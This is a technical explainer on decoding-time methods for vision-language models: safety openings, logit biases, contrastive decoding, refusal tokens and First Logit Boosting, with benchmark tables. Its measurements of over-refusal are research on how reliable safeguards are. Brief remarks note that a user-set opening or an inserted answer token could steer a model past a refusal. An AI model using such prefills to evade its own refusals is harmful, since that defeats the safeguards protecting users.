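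This is compatible with ETA, where the opening "As an AI assistant," worked fairly well without mentioning safety. Chatbots have used that phrase in so many refusals that Ding and colleagues' own list of refusal phrases contains part of it, whereas "Think again" has no such association. A useful opening probably has to make safe continuations more likely, through either its meaning or the text that usually follows it. A developer can't tell from the wording alone whether an opening will do so in a particular model.

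The best choice also depends on how reliable the flag is. If the probe wrongly flags the kettle question, "Sorry, answering this question will generate harmful content, because" almost forces the model to refuse, while "As an AI assistant, I" still lets it give instructions for descaling the kettle. An explicit refusal makes more sense when false alarms are rare and a harmful answer would do serious damage.

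### Every response or only flagged ones

Adding a fixed opening to every response requires no detector and can't miss an attack, but it also changes the answers to ordinary questions. Ding and colleagues didn't test this, but they compared stricter and looser rules for when ETA intervenes, which gives some idea of how much ordinary answers would be affected.

| When ETA intervenes (LLaVA-1.5 7B, 2023) | Unsafe rate | TextVQA accuracy | Wrong flags |
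|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 46.04% | 58.20% | – |
| Both evaluators flag | 16.98% | 58.15% | 0.34% |
| Only the response evaluator's flag counts | 13.21% | 57.57% | 1.76% |
| Only the image evaluator's flag counts | 12.45% | 55.52% | 4.44% |
| Either evaluator flags | 11.70% | 55.11% | 5.98% |

If ETA intervened when either evaluator flagged a problem, about 31 unsafe responses would remain instead of 45, so requiring both to flag one accounts for roughly a third of ETA's remaining failures. The change would lower accuracy on TextVQA by about three points.

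The wrong flags appear to be on TextVQA questions. If so, LLaVA would have answered about 58% of the wrongly flagged 5.98% correctly, so replacing those answers could lower accuracy by at most about 3.5 points. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points, so nearly every correct answer that ETA replaced would have become a wrong one. This is probably because TextVQA expects a few words, such as the name on a sign, while ETA produces full sentences that start with "As an AI assistant,". The scorer might not accept such a sentence even if it contains the right name. An opening like this is a poor fit for any service that needs short answers, and putting it on every response would make the problem much worse.

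*Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) similarly reports that adding safety instructions directly to the user's query often makes models refuse harmless requests. An opening that the model reads as its own words may have a different effect, so a developer would need to measure over-refusal for it separately.

Conditional openings avoid most of these drawbacks but depend on the detector, and a better detector can't make up for a weak intervention. ECSO, an earlier method from 2024, has the vision-language model judge its own draft and, if the draft is unsafe, replaces the image with a written caption before trying again. Against an attack that combined a manipulated image with added text, ECSO only lowered LLaVA-1.5 7B's unsafe rate from 97.5% to 95.0%. When Ding and colleagues kept ECSO's detector but switched to ETA's opening and sentence selection, the rate fell to 25.0%. ETA with its own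 detectors reached 22.5%. ECSO's detector had therefore caught most of these attacks, but replacing the image with a caption rarely made the response safe.

A fixed opening can also weaken a model's refusals, so a service should not let users set one without checking the full response.

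## Shifting the odds among possible first tokens

A developer can raise or lower the logits of the candidate first tokens instead of writing the opening outright. Yes/no questions are the clearest case because the first token is the answer, but the method also works on captions, for example by raising the odds of "The".

### A constant bias

Suppose someone asks whether the invented kitchen photograph shows a fork, which it doesn't, and the model gives "Yes" a logit of 2.0 and "No" a logit of 1.4. Leaving aside all other tokens, the probability of "Yes" is

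1 / (1 + e^(−(2.0 − 1.4))) = 64.6%

Subtracting 1 from the logit of "Yes" changes the gap from 0.6 to −0.4 and lowers the probability of "Yes" to 40.1%. Greedy decoding now gives the correct answer, "No".

But the same subtraction applies to every question, whatever the photograph shows. The table gives invented gaps (the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No") for eight objects.

| Object | In the photograph | Gap | No shift | "Yes" lowered by 0.5 | "Yes" lowered by 1 |
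|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | Yes | 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sink | Yes | 1.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cup | Yes | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) |
| Bottle | Yes | 0.2 | Yes | No (wrong) | No (wrong) |
| Fork | No | 0.6 | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | No |
| Knife | No | 0.4 | Yes (wrong) | No | No |
| Spoon | No | −0.5 | No | No | No |
| Person | No | −2.0 | No | No | No |

The model gets six of the eight right every time. It makes two false "Yes" errors without a shift and two false "No" errors with the larger shift. No constant shift can fix both kinds of error, because the fork has a larger gap than the bottle and adding a constant to every gap doesn't change their order. The AUC depends only on that order, so it stays at 87.5%.

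A constant bias can still raise accuracy if a model gives one answer too often. The gain depends on how often the objects in the questions are present, and that rate may be very different in a real service than in a benchmark where half of the objects are present.

The bias also has to apply to tokens the model produces. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, recorded the first token that LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023), compressed to four bits per weight, produced for each of 9,000 POPE questions. It was always "Yes" or "No" with a space in front, so a small bias on lowercase "yes" or "no" without the space would probably change nothing.

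Reading the wrong tokens changes the score. When Jayakumar and Thilak compared only the two lowercase tokens on the adversarial split, they misread 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "Yes", and F1 fell from 82.2 to 76.1. The six papers on hallucination methods that they surveyed don't state which tokens they read, and five report adversarial gains smaller than this drop. Token IDs also differ between models, so using LLaVA-1.5's full set of "Yes" and "No" tokens on Qwen2-VL 7B (2024) gave an F1 of zero.

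### Visual contrastive decoding

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) replaces the constant with a bias that depends on the image and the question. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, run the model on the original image v and on a copy v′ covered in random noise. With x as the text prompt, they choose each token y from

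p(y) = softmax[(1 + α) × logit(y | v, x) − α × logit(y | v′, x)]

They set α, the strength of the contrast, to 1. They set β, the minimum fraction of the top token's probability that a token must have to meet the plausibility constraint, to 0.1. The method acts at every step, but a one-word answer depends only on the first.

For a yes/no question, let d be the gap between "Yes" and "No" with the original image and d′ the gap with the noisy one. At α = 1, VCD changes the gap to 2d − d′, so greedy decoding answers "Yes" when d is greater than d′/2 instead of when d is greater than zero.

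The gap for the fork is 0.6. If the noisy photograph gives a gap of 1.6, because forks are common in kitchens, the threshold rises to 0.8 and the answer becomes "No", as intended. But noise can also hide objects, which makes "No" more likely for the noisy photograph. If the noisy gap is −2, the threshold falls to −1, which has the same effect as adding 1 to the logit of "Yes". If most noisy images give a gap near −2, VCD is close to a constant bias towards "Yes".

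At β = 0.1, the constraint keeps a token only if its logit is within about 2.3 of the highest, so VCD can't reverse a confident answer. When the model samples, the constraint also removes the small chance of a random wrong answer.

With sampling, Leng and colleagues raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 7B on POPE's COCO images from 83.3% to 87.7% on the random split, 81.9% to 85.4% on the popular split and 79.0% to 80.9% on the adversarial split. On every split, recall rose by about ten points and precision fell.

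Their appendix shows that VCD helps less under greedy decoding, raising accuracy from 87.1% to 88.5% on the random split. The precision and recall figures imply that the share of present objects the model missed fell from 23.7% to 15.4%, while the share of absent objects it accepted rose from 2.1% to 7.6%. Without VCD, switching from sampling to greedy decoding added 3.8 points.

### The Mirage study

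Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that contrastive decoding doesn't reduce object hallucination. They attribute its gains on POPE to a one-directional shift towards "Yes" and to the plausibility constraint, which makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding.

They tested VCD and two related methods. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image but adds a misleading instruction to the prompt for the second pass. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only a few image tokens that received little attention.

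**The shift towards "Yes".** Under greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "Yes" to only 39.2% of the questions on COCO's random split, where half the objects asked about are present. VCD raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial split of GQA, another image dataset, VCD raised the share of "Yes" answers from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

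Yin and colleagues also looked at the answers to the noisy images alone, and only 28.2% of those on the COCO split were "Yes". Together with the accuracy, this implies that the model said "Yes" to 1.5% of absent objects with noise and 2.1% without it. The noise mostly hid real objects, although it was supposed to bring out hallucinations. Subtracting the logits from the noisy images therefore pushed the answers towards "Yes".

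To test whether such a push was enough to explain the gains, they built two control methods that use no second image:

- Prompt-based adjustment adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question.
- Output-layer modification changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" differ by less than a set amount, τ.

If "Yes" and "No" have nearly all the probability, the second control is equivalent to a constant bias. For example, setting τ to 0.46 has the same effect as adding 1 to the logit of "Yes" under greedy decoding.

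| LLaVA-1.5 7B, greedy, COCO: accuracy (share of "Yes") | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 87.1% (39.2%) | 85.8% (40.4%) | 83.6% (42.6%) |
| VCD | 88.6% (46.4%) | 86.2% (48.8%) | 81.9% (53.1%) |
| SID | 87.9% (42.4%) | 85.1% (45.1%) | 82.3% (47.9%) |
| Prompt-based adjustment | 87.6% (40.2%) | 86.2% (41.6%) | 83.7% (44.0%) |
| Output-layer modification | 89.6% (44.2%) | 87.3% (46.5%) | 83.6% (50.1%) |

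Output-layer modification beat VCD on all three splits, and did so again on LLaVA-1.5 13B and Qwen-VL-Chat 7B (both 2023).

On GQA and a third dataset, A-OKVQA, both LLaVA models answered "Yes" more often to begin with. VCD lowered accuracy on all six splits for both models, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. Output-layer modification usually lowered it more, by up to 6.3 points.

**The plausibility constraint.** In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models sample their answers and applied the constraint without any contrast. In one example, LLaVA gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. The cutoff is one tenth of 91.2%, or 9.12%, so the constraint removes "Yes" and the model always gives the correct answer, "No".

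| Gain over plain sampling, LLaVA-1.5 7B (points) | Constraint alone | Full VCD |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| COCO, popular | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| COCO, adversarial | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| A-OKVQA, random | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| A-OKVQA, popular | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| A-OKVQA, adversarial | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| GQA, random | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| GQA, popular | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| GQA, adversarial | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The paper's text reports that the constraint improves GQA results by about 2.5%, but its results for the three models show gains of 1.2 to 1.6 points. The paper also claims that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the improvement. That fits six of the nine rows, but on COCO's random split the constraint explains less than half of the improvement. The shift towards "Yes" probably explains much of the rest, since VCD raised the share of "Yes" answers on that split from 39.8% to 46.4%, while the constraint alone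 left it unchanged.

The constraint moves sampling toward greedy search, as *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) also found, but at β = 0.1 "greedy search" is too strong a description. Constrained sampling got 85.4% on COCO's random split and true greedy decoding got 87.1%, because the constraint still leaves the choice random when the top tokens have similar probabilities.

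VCD's original experiments point to the same conclusion. On MME, a benchmark of mostly perceptual yes/no questions, raising β, the strictness of the constraint, from 0 to 0.5 increased LLaVA-1.5's perception score from 1,299 to 1,474. Varying α, the strength of the contrast, between 0.25 and 1 moved the score only between 1,313 and 1,341, which is within the spread between runs.

Contrastive decoding did not improve greedily decoded captions either. Yin and colleagues found that the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and to 24.9% with SID. However, Ha and colleagues measured an improvement from VCD on AMBER with sampled captions, so the evidence on longer text is mixed.

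### Does the criticism cover every contrastive method?

The Mirage controls show that a higher POPE score isn't evidence that a model uses the image better. Some contrastive methods may still work differently from a constant bias, because two methods can get the same score by correcting answers to different questions. The VCD, ICD and SID teams do not appear to have published a reply.

One result in the original VCD paper doesn't fit the explanation. For InstructBLIP (2023) on the random split, recall stayed at about 79%, while precision rose from 81.7% to 88.6%. This implies that the model answered "Yes" for about 10.3% of absent objects, down from 17.8%, which a push towards "Yes" can't produce. The constraint may have helped, because the model was sampling. Yin and colleagues didn't test InstructBLIP. The figures are also doubtful, because the paper prints identical VCD results, including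 the standard deviations, for the 7B and 13B versions on all three splits. At least one set is probably a copying error.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *CONCOR*. They first separated the two kinds of error on POPE, most likely with LLaVA-1.5 7B, their main test model. Their comparison included AvisC, a contrastive method that alters visual tokens based on how much attention they receive.

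| | Present objects recognized | Absent objects accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |

VCD missed fewer of the present objects, but it wrongly reported absent ones more often by almost the same amount. If only 20% of the objects were present instead of half, the same error rates would give an accuracy of 87.0% with VCD and 88.4% without it. AvisC reduced both kinds of error. Chen and colleagues class SID with VCD as a bias towards "Yes", but SID recognized four percentage points more of the present objects, while its accuracy on the absent ones fell by less than one point. Without an AUC, it isn't clear whether a constant bias could do as well.

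Their main test avoids the yes/no problem by giving five objects to choose from for each of 2,000 COCO images. In the simpler version, only one of the five is in the image. For each option, the researchers subtract the second pass's logit from the original logit at the first answer position. If the difference is larger for the object in the image than for the others on average, the contrast favours the correct answer.

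| LLaVA-1.5 7B, one correct option | Contrast favours the truth | Errors fixed / introduced | Accuracy at α = 1 | Accuracy at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% of questions | 62 / 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 135 / 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 288 / 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 255 / 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD's contrast favoured the wrong objects more often than the right one, so strengthening it made the answers worse. AvisC improved accuracy on all four models in the study. ICD also produced a gain, but not on InstructBLIP, where it lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 41.7% on the 7B version and from 21.8% to 12.8% on the 13B version. The Mirage conclusion therefore holds up well for VCD but is too broad for contrastive decoding in general. A constant bias is still worth trying first, since it needs no second pass.

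Contrastive methods can also fail when the competing answers are close. Jayakumar and Thilak tested nine corrections of their own, including three contrastive ones, on LLaVA-1.5 7B using POPE's adversarial split. None of the nine beat the unmodified model.

### Trying several first tokens

A developer doesn't have to decide in advance which first token to make more likely. Wang and Zhou's text-only method completes a response from each of several first tokens and favours the response whose final answer has the highest confidence. Confidence here is the difference in probability between the top two tokens where the answer appears.

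Branching can't help much when the response is a bare "Yes" or "No". Each branch ends at its first token, so the branches can be compared only by their original probabilities, which greedy decoding already uses. Branching is more promising when the model reasons or describes the image before it answers. For the kitchen question, one response might start with "Yes", while another might start with "The counter holds" and list the objects before answering.

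Selecting by confidence could still favour the wrong response, because a strong language prior can give a model high confidence that the image contains a knife when it doesn't. For images, the selection rule would need some check against the picture. Wang and Zhou also acknowledge that their confidence measure is less precise for open-ended answers, and that generating the extra responses requires more computation. Ten branches produce roughly ten times as much text, although the model needs to process the image and prompt only once.

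### A first token trained to signal refusal

The first word of a response to an open request rarely shows whether the model is about to refuse, but training can add a first token that does. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the text-only model Llama-3 8B on responses that started with one of two new tokens, one marking a refusal and the other an answer. The model learned to produce the appropriate token first and then refuse or answer to match.

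The developer can then choose a threshold T and insert the refusal token whenever its probability exceeds T. With only two candidates, this is equivalent to a logit bias. For example, under greedy decoding, a threshold of 0.1 gives the same result as adding about 2.2 to the refusal token's logit.

Jain and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 requests it should refuse and 379 similar ones it should answer. They also trained a version with five refusal tokens, one for each category, such as unsafe requests or questions that can't be answered as asked.

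| Llama-3 8B | F1 for refusals | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no special tokens | 0.918 | 18.2% |
| One refusal token, no threshold | 0.940 | 13.3% |
| One refusal token, T = 0.1 | 0.938 | 22.8% |
| Five refusal tokens, no threshold | 0.935 | 11.6% |
| Five refusal tokens, T = 0.1 for two categories | 0.946 | 11.9% |

Lowering the threshold for every request made the model refuse far more of the harmless ones. Lowering it only for the two categories with the lowest refusal rates raised F1 with almost no increase in over-refusal. A logit bias of 4 on the same two tokens gave an F1 of 0.943. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the threshold using the same requests they tested on.

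The first token doesn't always match the rest of the response. In 29 of 1,048 cases the model produced the single refusal token and then answered anyway, often after a disclaimer that it had no personal opinions. In 46 of 323 cases it produced the answer token and then refused. A test that read only the first token would have mislabeled about 5% of the responses.

Training also needs harmless requests that resemble the ones the model should refuse. In a related experiment, researchers trained the model to refuse questions about events after its training data ended, but included no similar questions that it could answer. Its refusals of ordinary trivia questions rose from about 0% to 15%. A vision-language version would probably need paired questions like those Zhao and colleagues proposed for probes. The service would also have to stop users from inserting the answer token themselves, because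 that token could steer the model past a refusal.

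## Carrying the first-step signal through the response

A fixed opening or a shifted first token affects the rest of a response only through the words it adds. At the first step, the model also computes a hidden state and, from it, logits for every possible token, but it normally discards both after picking a token. Two methods from 2026 save one of them and reuse it at every later step. First Logit Boosting adds back the logits, and Context Embedding Injection adds back the hidden state. Both assume that the image influences the model most at the start of a response and less as the text grows.

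### How the image's influence changes with length

One way to measure the image's influence is to run the model with and without the image at each position and compare the two sets of probabilities. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, did this with LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023) on LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 questions about 24 images. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p(i) × ln(p(i) / q(i)), summed over every token i

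Here p is the probability with the image and q the probability without it. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The average divergence was 1.36 at the first token, 0.53 at the second and 0.97 at the third. It then ranged from 0.36 to 0.76 and was 0.42 at the thirteenth. If the model is certain of a token with the image, a divergence of 1.36 means that it would give the same token a probability of 26% without the image, and 0.42 means 66%.

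Most of the drop comes right after the first token. The decline is much gentler after that, with an average of 0.66 over the second to seventh tokens and 0.47 over the eighth to thirteenth. Ren and colleagues suggest that the values fluctuate because many tokens don't name objects. Thirteen tokens is also short compared with a detailed caption of about 100.

A falling divergence doesn't prove that the model is using the image less. The run without the image still has the text written so far, which contains information from the image. Once a caption includes "a white kettle on the counter", the next few words are easier to predict from the text alone, so the two runs would agree more even if the model described the image perfectly.

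The link between low divergence and hallucination has better support. On POPE's COCO questions (random split), the divergence averaged 1.20 when LLaVA-1.5 7B answered correctly and 0.46 when it hallucinated. These are yes/no questions, so the averages mostly describe the first token. The first step is therefore sometimes poorly grounded in the image too, and a method that stores it will then carry a weak or wrong signal forward.

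*The Hidden Life of Tokens* instead tracked where words ranked among LLaVA-1.5's 32,000 tokens at every step as the model captioned 500 COCO images, averaging over its last five layers. GPT-4o sorted the words into three groups: visible things the caption mentioned, visible things it left out, and hallucinations. Between the first and last thirds of the caption, words for visible things fell in the ranking and hallucinated words rose. Shikra, another model from 2023, showed the same pattern.

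Part of that pattern follows from how the researchers chose the words. A hallucinated word has to rank near the top when the model writes it, and hallucinations tend to come late in a caption. This selection effect doesn't apply to words for visible things that the caption never mentioned, and those words stayed at around 5,000th place throughout. The model apparently kept some visual information that it didn't use.

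Researchers agree less about the cause. Ha and colleagues attribute it to the way most of these models encode position. Rotary positional embedding (RoPE) rotates each token's vectors by an angle that depends on its position, so the attention between two tokens depends partly on how far apart they are. Image tokens come near the start of the sequence, so each new word is further from them than the last, and in this account attention to the image weakens as a result. Ha and colleagues take this explanation from earlier work. Their own measurements show only that, as expected, real objects become less probable and hallucinated ones more probable as the caption grows.

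*The Hidden Life of Tokens* offers another hypothesis: language priors build up in the model's hidden states and dilute the visual information. It also warns against using attention weights as evidence. Some tokens collect information from many others and pass it on, so a model can attend little to the image tokens directly and still have access to their content.

### First Logit Boosting

First Logit Boosting works in four steps.

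1. The model processes the image and prompt as usual, and the software stores the first-step logits, l₀.
2. At each later step t, the software discards every token whose original probability is below one tenth of the top token's.
3. It adds w(t) × l₀ to the logits of the remaining tokens.
4. The model picks the next token from the adjusted logits.

The weight rises with the length of the response:

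w(t) = 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.05t))

The table shows the effect on two tokens whose first-step logits differ by 2.

| Step | Weight | Added to the gap | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.118 | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| 20 | 0.190 | 0.38 | 1.46 |
| 50 | 0.275 | 0.55 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 0.298 | 0.60 | 1.81 |

Suppose a caption of the invented kitchen has reached step 50 with "next to the chopping board is a", and "knife" leads "bowl" by 0.4. If "bowl" was 2 points ahead of "knife" at the first step, the boost adds 0.55 to its score and puts it ahead by 0.15. If "bowl" led by less than about 1.45 at the first step, "knife" stays ahead.

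Step 2 includes a plausibility constraint because the highest first-step logits belong to words that open a caption. If "The" was 15 points ahead of "bowl" at the first step, the boost would favour "The" over "bowl" by about 4 points in mid-sentence. The constraint normally rules out "The" there because it is already very improbable. When Ha and colleagues removed the constraint, they saw stray uses of "The" in mid-sentence.

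They compared the method with three contrastive ones. VCD contrasts the original logits with those for a noisy image, and ICD contrasts them with those for a misleading instruction. M3ID uses a run without the image and strengthens the contrast as the response grows, so it also targets fading. All the captions came from random sampling, and the results are averages over three runs.

| Sampled captions | AMBER: CHAIR | AMBER: Hal | AMBER: Cover | COCO: captions with a hallucination |
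|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023)** | | | | |
| No intervention | 11.5% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 57.5% |
| VCD | 9.9% | 43.4% | 51.2% | 57.0% |
| ICD | 9.1% | 40.6% | 51.2% | 53.0% |
| M3ID | 9.8% | 48.4% | 55.6% | 54.5% |
| First Logit Boosting | 6.1% | 31.6% | 50.4% | 43.5% |
| **InstructBLIP 7B (2023)** | | | | |
| No intervention | 11.6% | 51.7% | 53.4% | 59.0% |
| VCD | 10.2% | 46.9% | 53.5% | 58.7% |
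| ICD | 12.1% | 51.4% | 52.6% | 65.7% |
| M3ID | 11.5% | 51.4% | 52.5% | 69.8% |
| First Logit Boosting | 9.0% | 43.8% | 53.6% | 52.5% |

First Logit Boosting had the lowest hallucination rates in every column without reducing coverage. It lowered AMBER's CHAIR by 5.4 points on LLaVA-1.5 but only 2.6 on InstructBLIP. On mPLUG-Owl2 (2023), it lowered CHAIR from 12.5% to 7.1%, while VCD lowered it only to 11.3%. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates less under greedy decoding, and there First Logit Boosting lowered CHAIR from 7.1% to 4.9%.

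The COCO results are a fairer test than the AMBER results because Ha and colleagues chose the method's settings on AMBER, then used them on COCO without further tuning.

First Logit Boosting also adds almost no computation. It needs one pass and one addition per token, and Ha and colleagues measured no loss of speed. VCD, ICD and M3ID need two passes per token and took about twice as long as standard decoding.

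The gains outside captioning were less clear. On MMHal-Bench, First Logit Boosting raised LLaVA-1.5's average score over five runs from 1.94 to 2.23, compared with 2.10 for VCD, but the 2.23 had a reported spread of 0.18. The advantage was larger for longer answers. On ConvBench, a test with three-turn conversations, the win rate rose from 13.2% to 15.9% in the first turn and by only half a percentage point in each of the other two.

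### How much of the gain comes from "The"

The boost favours the nouns that had high logits at the first step, which should help if those nouns are in the image. It also favours "The" whenever "The" is plausible, mainly at the start of a sentence. Ha and colleagues separated the two effects by masking part of the stored logits.

| LLaVA-1.5 7B, AMBER | CHAIR | Hal | Cover | Cog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
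| No intervention | 11.9% | 48.8% | 49.6% | 4.4% |
| Noun logits only | 9.2% | 41.1% | 50.3% | 4.7% |
| "The" only | 6.5% | 29.9% | 50.6% | 2.4% |
| All logits | 5.7% | 30.7% | 50.3% | 2.4% |

Boosting "The" alone lowered CHAIR by 5.4 points, or 87% of the full method's 6.2-point reduction. It did slightly better than the full method on Hal, the share of captions with at least one hallucination. The noun logits alone lowered CHAIR by 2.7 points and didn't improve Cog, the rate of hallucinations that AMBER's annotators had listed as likely.

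This is a problem for the explanation behind the method. "The" is the most likely first word in a caption of almost any photograph, so its first-step logit contains very little information about any particular photograph. A developer could probably get most of the gain by adding a rising bias to "The", without storing any visual information.

The two partial gains add up to 8.1 points, more than the full method achieved, so they must overlap, possibly because all three versions seem to use the plausibility constraint, which can reduce hallucinations by itself when a model samples. The experiment has no version with only the constraint, so it may overstate what the nouns and "The" each contribute. The strength of the boost to "The" may also differ between versions. If the masked entries were zero, the "The"-only version added a share of that token's raw logit, while in the full method only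 the difference between its logit and those of other tokens matters.

Starting a sentence with "The" might reduce hallucination because such sentences often return to something already in the caption. Sentences that start with "There is also" or "In addition" usually introduce something new, which gives the model another chance to hallucinate. Ha and colleagues offer a similar explanation and add that the model probably picked the earlier objects while the image still strongly influenced it.

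The noun counts fit this account. The word after "the" was a real AMBER object 2,424 times and a hallucinated one 150 times, a hallucination rate of 5.8%. After "a", the counts were 853 and 248, a rate of 22.5%. But English grammar would produce much of this difference in any text. "A" usually introduces an object and "the" usually refers back to it, so one real kettle can add several to the count for "the".

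A caption counts toward Hal if it contains even one hallucination, so repetition can't explain the fall in Hal. Cover stayed at about 50%, so the captions didn't leave out more of the real objects. But they contained fewer nouns overall, 15,215 with "The" alone compared with 16,397 without any intervention. The boost seems to have made the model introduce fewer imagined objects while describing the real ones about as fully. That is a real improvement on this measure, even if it comes more from sentence structure than from visual information.

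Ha and colleagues also looked at LLaVA-1.5's captions without the boost. Hallucinated nouns became much more probable at later positions in sentences that didn't start with "The", but only slightly more probable in sentences that did. Two words at the same position are equally far from the image, so distance alone can't explain the difference. However, the model may choose "The" when it has something definite to describe, so the experiment that boosted "The" is stronger evidence than this comparison.

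Another result fits poorly with the fading explanation. If the method works by counteracting a loss that grows with length, its weight should need to grow too. Ha and colleagues tried rising, falling and constant weights on AMBER and scored each by averaging Cover with 100 minus CHAIR. The best scores were 72.3 for the rising weight, 72.2 for the falling one and 71.75 for the constant one. Standard decoding would score about 69.3. The difference between the rising and falling weights is no larger than the usual variation between runs.

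Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

| Tokens in LLaVA-1.5's captions | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| Real AMBER objects | 1.95 |
| Hallucinated AMBER objects | 3.27 |
| Nouns after "the" | 2.00 |
| Nouns after "a" | 3.19 |

With natural logarithms, an entropy of 2.00 is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.19 to choosing among about 24. Ha and colleagues conclude that "The" reduces hallucination by making the model less uncertain. The same numbers would also result if "the" usually precedes a repeated noun, which is easier to predict than a new one. The average entropy of all nouns fell only from 2.31 to 2.21 with "The" alone and to 2.18 with the full method.

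A stronger boost makes the captions more monotonous, with more sentences starting with "The". The standard version uses a maximum weight of 0.3, and the table shows the results for other maximum weights.

| Maximum weight | Sentences starting with "The" | CHAIR | Cover | Diversity (GPT-4V, 1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard decoding) | 67.4% | 11.9% | 49.6% | 5.36 |
| 0.1 | 83.1% | 7.5% | 51.1% | 6.23 |
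| 0.3 | 89.4% | 5.7% | 50.3% | 6.34 |
| 0.5 | 91.3% | 5.8% | 49.2% | 6.10 |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 5.3% | 48.7% | 6.22 |

In the standard version, the odds that a sentence starts with "The" rose from about 2:1 to more than 8:1. A weight of 0.1 still achieved about 70% of the method's reduction in CHAIR, so a developer who dislikes the repetition can use a lower weight. Raising the weight above 0.3 hardly changed CHAIR and reduced coverage.

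The diversity scores rose even though nine sentences in ten started with the same word. GPT-4V may not have judged diversity separately from accuracy. In Ha and colleagues' printed example, it marked down the standard caption's diversity partly because the caption contained hallucinations. GPT-4V also always received the standard caption first, so a preference for later answers would have favoured the boosted ones. The same applies to a separate comparison in which the scores rose from 5.01 to 7.28 for accuracy and from 5.47 to 6.51 for detail. Counting the different words and sentence patterns in each caption would test diversity better.

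### Context Embedding Injection

In *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026) store the final layer's hidden state at the last prompt token, from which the model computes its first-step logits. They call this vector the context embedding.

They first checked whether this vector matches objects in the image better than hallucinated ones. Using InstructBLIP's captions for AMBER, they compared it with the output layer's vectors for real and hallucinated objects, and the real objects matched more closely. One of their measures, the dot product, is the same calculation that produces a token's first-step logit, so the result extends Ha and colleagues' single-image illustration to a whole dataset.

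**The static form.** At every step, the software pauses at one layer, blends the current hidden state with the stored one, and lets the remaining layers continue from the blend:

blended state = (1 − α) × current state + α × stored state

The weight α is the same for every token. Fazli and colleagues blend at layer 10, after finding that layers 10 to 15 gave the largest improvements.

The blend would be almost the same as First Logit Boosting if it took place at the very end, on the normalized state from which the model computes its logits. The new logits would then be

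(1 − α) × logit(t) + α × l₀ = (1 − α) × [logit(t) + (α / (1 − α)) × l₀]

With α at 0.25, the stored logits would have a weight of 0.33 relative to the current ones, close to the maximum of 0.3 in First Logit Boosting. The combined logits would also be scaled by 0.75, which acts like a temperature of 1.33. Blending at layer 10 is no longer equivalent to First Logit Boosting, because the later layers transform the blend. The change also lasts longer, because later tokens attend to the altered vectors, whereas First Logit Boosting affects later tokens only through the words it selects.

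Blending at layer 10 mixes a final-layer vector with one from much earlier in the model. Different layers don't represent information in exactly the same way, which *The Hidden Life of Tokens* lists as a limitation of reading early layers through the output layer. Finding the best layer and weight therefore takes trial and error on each model.

Words like "of" and "is" depend little on the image, so the dynamic form changes α from token to token. It runs the model twice at each step. After the first run, it takes the tokens with the highest final probabilities and applies the output layer to each earlier layer to find how much probability that layer would have given them. It averages the results over all layers to get a number M between 0 and 1. A high M means that these tokens were already likely in the early layers.

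Fazli and colleagues found that M tends to be lower for hallucinated objects than for real ones, so a low M triggers a stronger blend:

α(t) = max(α_max × cos((π / 2) × M / β), 0)

The second run uses this weight and produces the token. The values of α_max (the largest possible weight) and β (the value of M at which blending stops) differ by model.

| | α_max | β | α at M = 0.1 | α at M = 0.3 | α at M = 0.5 |
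|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B (2023) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023) | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B (2024) | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0 |

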